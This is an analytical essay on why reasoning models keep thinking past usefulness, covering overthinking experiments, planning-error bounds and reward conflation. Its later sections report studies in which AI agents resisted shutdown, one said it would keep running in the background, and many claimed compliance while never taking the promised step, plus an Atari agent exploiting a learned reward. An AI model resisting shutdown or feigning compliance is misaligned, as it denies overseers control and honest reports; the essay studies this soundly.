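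Some thought is useful even on these questions, because the model has to find out that something is missing. Fan and colleagues looked for the first step at which a model wrote that the question might be unsolvable. On the incomplete grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote this in 95.5 percent of its responses, on average at about the second step, but its responses averaged 54 steps. QwQ-32B did so almost every time, also at about the second step, and its responses averaged 98 steps. After that, the models reread the question, guessed what the user had meant and tried out assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response on average, compared with about four times when the question was complete.

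A model can doubt early on that a question has an answer without knowing that it has none. A person who thinks "maybe this can't be done" at the start of a hard crossword usually finds that it can. If nearly all the problems in a model's training had answers, nearly all its early doubts were mistaken, and it was right to continue.

The reward can also make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a training program gives 1 for an answer that matches the official one and 0 for anything else, including saying that information is missing. On a problem that looks unsolvable, declining scores 0, while a guess with a 2 percent chance of being right scores 0.02 on average. A model trained like this will tend to keep looking for an answer. The training has favoured producing an answer, though the model may appear to value thinking for its own sake.

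### A correct solution in the middle

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three models intact problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, along with the solution to each. DeepSeek had made two of the models, with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters, by training smaller models to imitate R1. The third, DeepScaleR, has 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained with reinforcement learning.

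The researchers let each model work on a problem and split its reasoning wherever it wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively". At each of these points, they then inserted the full correct solution as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. With the solution already in its text, a model could have given the answer at once, but the models often wrote much more, including doubts about the solution, and sometimes replaced it with a wrong answer. This happened with all three models, though the amount of extra text varied greatly between problems. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote fewer than 2,000 further tokens before settling on the right answer on four problems, and considerably more on the rest.

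In one problem, no model confidently gave the right answer even when given the solution. One response did settle on the correct answer, 315, almost 3,000 tokens after the solution appeared, with the remark that this might be right "given the time I have". In another problem, DeepScaleR began to accept the solution consistently when it came after 17 of the model's own thoughts, and the model then wrote much less. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw this pattern only twice. They suggest that the model may have needed to do that much work of its own before it could use the solution.

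The paper attributes the general behaviour to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. This cannot be the direct cause in the two models that learned by imitation, although they may have copied the results of such training from R1. It is hard to say how common outright rejection of the solution was, because the paper describes individual problems and counts extra tokens but gives no overall rejection rate.

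### Why might a model keep going?

The models had no reason to trust the inserted solution. It began with "Alternatively", like the other ideas in their own reasoning, and on hard problems most of those ideas are wrong. Suppose 20 percent of a model's alternatives are correct, and 80 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones pass a quick check. Of 100 alternatives, 16 correct ones and 24 wrong ones would pass. An alternative that passes therefore has only a 40 percent chance of being right, so a second check is well worth making.

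With these figures, the model is like a rat that has not yet tasted the spoiled food, because it lacks the experimenters' knowledge that more thinking is useless. This explanation fits the incomplete questions less well, at least the simplest ones. More checking cannot reveal the value of ln(a + b), and DeepSeek-R1's responses expressed doubt about such formulas every time.

Even a model that could tell its thinking was useless might have no incentive to stop. As the analysis of training rewards showed, a reward that ignores length does not discourage idle steps. People do have an incentive to stop, because mental effort tires them and takes time they could spend on something else. A model trained with no penalty for extra tokens can think for another 3,000 tokens without giving up anything it learned to pursue.

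Fan and colleagues' last experiment supports the third possibility, a procedure that runs without any stored value. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without special training in reasoning, to imitate just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the meaningless formulas. It then wrote far longer responses to ordinary grade-school problems, wrote even more when a premise was missing, and declined less often. This training only made text like R1's more likely and never rewarded the model for an answer, so we have no reason to think that it acquired an estimate of how good it is to keep thinking. A model can therefore learn to persist in useless thought without valuing thought as a means. R1 itself did learn from rewards, and the experiment doesn't show what R1 has stored.

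These explanations predict different behavior. A model that continues because it is uncertain of the answer should stop when it gets convincing evidence that the answer is right, such as confirmation from a checking program that has always been reliable. A model that continues because nothing discourages it should stop after enough training in which each extra token lowers its reward. A model that runs a fixed procedure may continue in both cases until further training changes the procedure. The experiments with missing premises and inserted solutions did not vary this kind of evidence or the reward for extra tokens, so their results fit all three explanations.

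### Can training remove the habit?

Developers can reduce unnecessary reasoning by changing what they reward. Wei and colleagues, for example, favoured attempts that ended soon after the answer appeared. More ambitious training, often called adaptive thinking, aims to make a model reason at length on hard questions and answer easy ones immediately.

A model that always reasons first is difficult to train in this way, for the same reason that the delivery program never corrected its value for driving past the depot. Suppose the model answers immediately in one attempt out of 10,000, and training uses eight attempts per problem. An immediate answer will turn up about once in every 1,250 problems. On all the others, every attempt includes reasoning, so the program that assigns the rewards can't compare reasoning with answering immediately. It can favour shorter reasoning over longer reasoning,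 but it can almost never reward the model for skipping reasoning. The developer can solve this by making the model begin some attempts without reasoning.

Preference training can leave the default in place too. The developer supplies pairs of responses, and training makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. If training makes an immediate answer ten times as likely, raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model will still reason first in 999 of 1,000 attempts. Training may have improved the model's preference on every pair without any change that a user would notice.

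A habit may survive training because the model hardly ever did anything else, and this kind of persistence is not evidence that the model values thinking. If training removed the habit easily, that would not prove that the model didn't value thinking, since training can change what a model pursues as well as how it pursues it. Fifty examples were enough to teach a small model to overthink, and a habit that is so easy to install need not be deeply connected to anything else in the model.

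### What the thinker would have to give up

People and models can both keep making an effort after it stops helping. For the effort to count as an end in itself, the agent must also represent it as an outcome, find new ways to achieve it and knowingly sacrifice some of its original goal. Clay and colleagues' participants come closest to meeting these conditions. They knew that the pay had ended, the levels of difficulty were clearly labelled, and the sums were new to them. But picking a higher number from a list takes very little planning. They also gave up none of the money they had originally worked for, because no level paid anything. The hard sums took more effort, but a person may accept a little extra effort because of a mild preference, out of habit or to avoid boredom.

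The experiment would be more informative if, after the same training, the researchers paid 5 cents for each easy sum and nothing for a hard one. If people who had earned money for effort turned down more of these payments than people without any training, the difference would measure how much they now valued effort itself. That value would be like the weight w that the planner might give to its comparisons. Offering the same choice a month later would show whether the preference had lasted.

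A comparable test for a language model would take more preparation. Researchers would first have to train the model until it reliably used two pieces of information: that a trusted program had confirmed its answer, and that each further token would lower its score. They could then give it new kinds of problems and see whether it kept checking confirmed answers even though this lowered its score. If it did, they could block the part of the response where it normally reasons. A model with only a fixed procedure for that part would probably stop checking, while one that valued checking for its own sake might do it elsewhere, such as in the comments of a program it was writing.

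## Does deeper reasoning reduce the influence of stored values?

An agent that searches several steps ahead still needs to estimate the value of what lies beyond the last step. It usually uses a stored estimate, as people do when they plan one or two moves and leave the rest to habit. The attenuation claim is easiest to defend for these stored values, because errors in them matter less the further ahead the agent searches, and a formula gives how much less. Support for the relocation claim comes from the other things an agent stores, such as its rules for which options to examine.

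### How a stored error fades

Suppose an agent has a stored value v(s) for every state s. The true value v\*(s) is the discounted reward it would collect from s onwards if it always acted in the best way. No stored value is wrong by more than ε. To look one step ahead, the agent replaces each stored value with

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] }

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and E the average over possible next states s′. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out two facts about this operation. It shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, and searching h steps ahead leads to the same choice as applying it h − 1 times and then looking one step ahead. A limit on the agent's loss follows:

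1. After h − 1 applications, the largest error is at most γʰ⁻¹ε.
2. Looking one more step ahead discounts the values once more, so the agent's estimate for each action is wrong by at most γʰε.
3. In the worst case, it overrates the action it picks by γʰε and underrates the best action by the same amount. The action it picks is then 2γʰε worse than the best one.
4. It could repeat this mistake at every step for ever. The total loss is at most 2γʰε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γʰε / (1 − γ).

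Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, proves the same bound for an agent that minimises costs. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 for a search of one step, about 7 for ten steps and about 0.1 for fifty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is uninformative until the search reaches seven steps, when it falls to 9.6. Searching deeper helps less when the agent is more patient. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have to search more than 750 steps ahead to reduce the bound to 0.1.

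An agent's loss can reach the bound in a problem with two states. In Bertsekas's example, restated with rewards, an agent in a yard can stay there at a penalty of 1.8 per step or move out to a road, where it earns 0 forever. The true value of both states is 0, but the stored value is 1 for the yard and −1 for the road. Looking one step ahead, the agent scores staying at −1.8 + 0.9 and leaving at 0 − 0.9. Both come to −0.9, so it may stay in the yard forever and lose 18. Looking two steps ahead, it scores staying at −2.61 and leaving at −0.81, so it leaves at once and loses nothing, although the bound for two steps allows a loss of 16.2.

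So the bound can exaggerate the harm stored values do. Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the bound overly conservative when the stored values are nearly right. It also doesn't account for the harmlessness of an error shared by all the values, such as adding 5 to each, which changes no choice. But deeper search improves only the guarantee, and in a particular case an agent that looks further ahead can still do worse than one that looks one step ahead.

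*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the strongest result in favour of attenuation. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the discount factor γ is below 1, a long enough search leads to optimal behaviour, however large the errors in the stored values. Suppose the delivery van can leave the yard by the depot road, which leads to a day's work worth 8, or by the ring road, which leads to one worth 9. The stored values are 2 too high on the depot side and 2 too low on the ring side, and γ is 0.9. If each step of search reduces the effect of these errors only by the guaranteed factor of 0.9, a ten-step search scores the depot road at 8.70 and the ring road at 8.30, so the van takes the depot road. A 14-step search scores them at 8.46 and 8.54, so the van takes the ring road, even though the stored values are as wrong as before.

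Even a few steps of search correct much of the error in a learned value estimate, and engineers rely on this effect. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) describes a planner for highway traffic that, for this reason, looks a short way ahead and uses a learned estimate for the rest of the journey.

### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, that it has the right reward, and that its search leaves nothing out. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with a separate term for two of these assumptions:

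loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γʰ) × [C + εₚ/2 + γʰε]

C depends on errors in the agent's model of the world, and εₚ is how far the plan it finds falls short of the best plan of the same length. The factor γʰ multiplies only the error in the stored values. With the figures used above, the part of the bound due to stored values falls from 18 for one-step plans to about 1 for ten-step plans and 0.01 for fifty-step plans. These results are lower than before because this version of the bound applies to an agent that carries out all h steps before planning again.

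The part due to the model need not shrink as the search gets deeper. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives C as a function of depth. Suppose the model puts at most 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next states, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the largest possible value is 10. The model then contributes 1.8 to the bound whether the search is one, ten or fifty steps deep. A deeper search uses the stored values less and the model more, and under these assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. If the delivery planner's map has the wrong speed limit for a road, searching further ahead only applies the wrong limit more often.

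Errors in estimated reward accumulate with each step of the search. If the agent misjudges the reward of each step by up to 0.1, its score for a plan can be off by 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a one-step bound in which the discount reduces the error in the stored values but not the error in the immediate cost.

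### A route that never comes up

The delivery planner now has a third way out of the yard, over a bridge, which leads to a day's work worth 12. The bridge is on the map, and the planner has the right travel times for it. But the planner takes its candidate routes from a stored rule that produces only the depot road and the ring road, perhaps because the bridge was closed when the planner was learning.

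When the planner searches one step ahead, it scores the depot road at 9.80 and the ring road at 7.20, so it takes the depot road and falls 4 short of the best day's work. When it searches 14 steps ahead, it takes the ring road and falls 3 short. At 50 steps, its scores of 8.01 and 8.99 are almost exactly right, but it still falls 3 short. Searching to the end of the round would remove the remaining error in the scores but would not bring the van any closer to the bridge.

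Adding the bridge to the list solves the problem at any search depth. Even if the stored value beyond the bridge were 2 too low, a one-step search would score the bridge at 10.20, ahead of the depot road at 9.80. A planner that looks one step ahead with the bridge on its list therefore does better than one that looks fifty steps ahead without it.

This is consistent with the result that a long enough search is optimal, because that result assumes that the agent compares every action at every step. Bertsekas also considers an agent that compares only some actions. If these always include its habitual action, and the agent knows the value of following its habit, it will do at least as well as the habit. This guarantee doesn't limit how far the agent can fall short of the best it could have done.

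Deeper search can also make the proposing rule more important. According to Efroni and colleagues, the work of searching a tree of possible futures generally grows exponentially with its depth. A planner that can examine a million sequences of moves can look six steps ahead if it considers ten options at each step, or about twenty steps ahead if it considers two. The twenty-step search reduces the error from stored values to 12 percent of its original size, compared with 53 percent for the six-step search. But it relies on a stored rule to discard eight of the ten options at each step. If the rule keeps the best option 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the best complete plan remains in the search only 36 percent of the time.

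In this case the relocation claim is partly right, because the planner now depends less on one stored item but more on another. Whether the total influence of its stored items rises or falls depends on the quality of the proposing rule. If the rule kept the best option 99.9 percent of the time at each step, the best plan would remain available about 98 percent of the time, and the deeper search would usually be the better choice.

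The effect of depth on each of the planner's stored items is as follows:

| Stored item | Effect of searching further ahead |
|---|---|
| Value of the states where the search ends | The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each step |
| Order in which the planner tries routes | No effect on the choice if the search finishes, but it can decide the choice if time runs out |
| Rule that proposes routes | Unchanged, and more important if the planner narrows its list to search deeper |
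| Map and travel times | Roughly unchanged |
| Reward, including any bonus for a means | Unchanged or stronger |
| Rule for when and how deeply to plan | Unchanged, because it sets the depth |

### When the mistake is in the reward

A bonus for a means is the item in this table that most resembles a new end, and here deeper reasoning can do harm. We can calculate how much in Marklund and colleagues' example, in which an agent settles at a costly means and never reaches the end. Let p be the probability that a move from the common state reaches the means, and let M be the reward at the end. An agent that always moves on earns an average of p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p) per step, the best possible result, while one that stays at the means earns −1.

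Mixing even a small share β of each state's value into the reward produces this worst possible policy if M is large enough and p is small enough. The proof shows that p below β/3 and M above 9/β² suffice. For example, if β is 0.1, these bounds are 1/30 for p and 900 for M.

With p = 0.03 and M = 1,000, an agent that always moves earns a true reward of 28.3 per step. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the means has a value of 942, because the end comes immediately after it. With β = 0.1, the conflated reward is 0 in the common state, about 93 at the means and about 997 at the end. An agent earns about 31 of this reward per step if it always moves, and 93 if it stays at the means. An agent that maximises the conflated reward therefore stays at the means and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

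One might expect a slightly conflated reward to help, by encouraging the agent to take the steps that a person would take. For a very short-sighted agent it does. Suppose an agent adds up the rewards over the next one or two steps, ignores everything after that, and plans again after every move. With the same figures, its average true reward per step is:

| Reward used for planning | Looks one step ahead | Looks two steps ahead |
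|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 28.3 |
| Conflated reward | 28.3 | −1 |

With the true reward, an agent that looks one step ahead sees only the −1 at the means and never leaves the common state, while an agent that looks two steps ahead acts optimally. With the conflated reward, the one-step agent goes to the means and then to the end. The two-step agent also goes to the means, but there it sees that it can stay for one step, collect 93, and still reach the end on the next. It stays, replans, reaches the same conclusion each time, and never leaves, which is the worst possible result.

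Marklund and colleagues study a misspecified reward function, not an agent whose own means have turned into ends. But the arithmetic does not depend on where the reward came from, so it would also apply to an agent that had begun to count part of a state's value as reward in its own planning. The 942 is harmless as a stored value at the end of a search, because the agent counts it once, in place of the rewards that will follow. It causes harm when part of it is included in the reward, because the agent then collects that part on every visit. An agent can therefore rely heavily on cached values without making this mistake.

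The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly. But they describe a similar failure in a 2018 experiment where agents learned to play Atari games with rewards inferred from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to go past a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

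### Does longer reasoning change what AI models pursue?

Language models don't search a fixed number of steps ahead, so the bound does not apply to them directly. Researchers can still test whether reasoning for longer changes how much a model values things that are usually only means to other goals. The most studied of these is staying in operation. A switched-off system can't do much for any goal, so most goals give it some reason to stay on.

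*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested how models answer multiple-choice questions about being turned off when asked to reason for different lengths, up to 16,384 tokens. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to say whether it is okay with that. As Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71 or 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

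Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question by writing that it had no such preferences. With a long reasoning budget, it wrote about reluctance and concern at no longer being able to help people, and often wrote that it was unsure whether these feelings were real or simulated. The first kind of answer might come from a standard denial the model had learned, and the second from a more reflective way of writing about itself that it had also learned. If so, longer reasoning replaced one stored response with another, and it is hard to say which better reflects what the model would do.

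This result is weak evidence for other reasons too. The questions measure what a model writes about being turned off, which may differ from what it does. The researchers tried 15 sets of safety-related questions and singled out this one because it showed the clearest trend. Most of the others showed weak or noisy trends. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer tests measure actions. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person lets an agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept new limits or pass its work to a replacement. In one, a research assistant learns that stopping for a security update will mean permanent deletion. As the assistant, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite said it would keep running in the background and never used the shutdown tool.

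Across all models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26.4 percent of episodes. The rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43 percent of these cases, the agent appeared to comply but, according to its action log, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. This supports the doubt about Gema and colleagues' questions, since an agent's words can be a poor guide to its actions.

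Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time, including how likely the work was to fail without the agent. This comes close to a devaluation test, because an agent that resists shutdown only to get the work done should stop resisting once others can be relied on to finish it. Only making the consequences less severe for the agent, for example by restricting it instead of deleting it, reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate. Four other changes reduced the cases in which they cited the task. We would expect this pattern if some resistance served the task and some did not. But the researchers note that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its actions, and they make no claim about what the agents intended.

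*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, is similarly cautious. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies, and concludes that these studies cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenarios trigger. In one of the studies, the model could keep its goal only by taking a harmful action, so it may just have been solving the problem it was given.

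*SurvAIval* compares models, pressures and types of decision, but it does not compare short reasoning with long. Testing whether more reasoning makes resistance to shutdown more or less common would require running the same agent through the same scenarios with different amounts of reasoning. Even if resistance increased, that would not by itself support the relocation claim. A model that reasons for longer may resist more often because it has noticed that shutdown would interrupt its task. The resistance would then come from fresh reasoning about how to finish the task, not from a stored value.

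The two claims make different predictions only when staying on is useless and the agent can tell. If another system is certain to finish the task equally well, an agent whose only goal is to finish it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. The attenuation claim predicts that longer reasoning will make resistance rarer here, as it made the van leave the depot road. If resistance stays as common or becomes more common, its source is probably something that reasoning does not correct, such as a reward for staying on or a rule that excludes shutting down from the options the agent considers.

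### Can reasoning revise the rules it runs on?

The planner could find the bridge by asking which roads on the map its list never includes, instead of looking further along the two roads already on the list. This takes no more depth, but the planner must treat the list as something it can examine, as it did when it tested its own rules in turn. A language model can do this in the middle of a problem, for example by writing that its approach isn't working and trying another. It might therefore use the same 1,000 extra tokens to follow one idea further, add new ideas, or question its method, and we can't tell which from the token count alone.

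Gema and colleagues' other experiments suggest that models often spend the extra reasoning on elaborating a stored method. In one, the researchers disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. A typical question mentions a room of people with a 50.7 percent chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models wrote that this resembled the birthday paradox and began to apply the complicated solution they had learned for it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when asked to reason more. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the question tended to make models more accurate, most clearly o3. The researchers think the additions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the models were less likely to apply the stored solution.

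In another experiment, reasoning did change a stored rule, but made it worse. Models had to predict students' grades from facts such as how long they studied and slept. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict much less, and its predictions got worse. It moved away from a good rule because it couldn't tell by reasoning alone that the new one was worse.

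When the researchers included 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades, the predictions improved, and Opus 4 kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned. The examples gave it real outcomes to check its reasoning against. The planner needs the same kind of check once its list includes the bridge. If it scores the bridge with stored values alone, more reasoning could lead it to reject the route as easily as to choose it, whereas driving the route one morning would give it a travel time to compare.

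Long reasoning may look more harmful than it is. A confused model writes more, so its longest answers would tend to be its worst even if the extra reasoning did no damage. In one set of tests, Gema and colleagues let each model choose how long to reason and ranked its five answers to each question by length. With five distracting statements added to a simple counting question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. This fall did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's results are better evidence of real harm. Its accuracy on the same kind of question fell with longer reasoning, from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent, even when the researchers set the amount.
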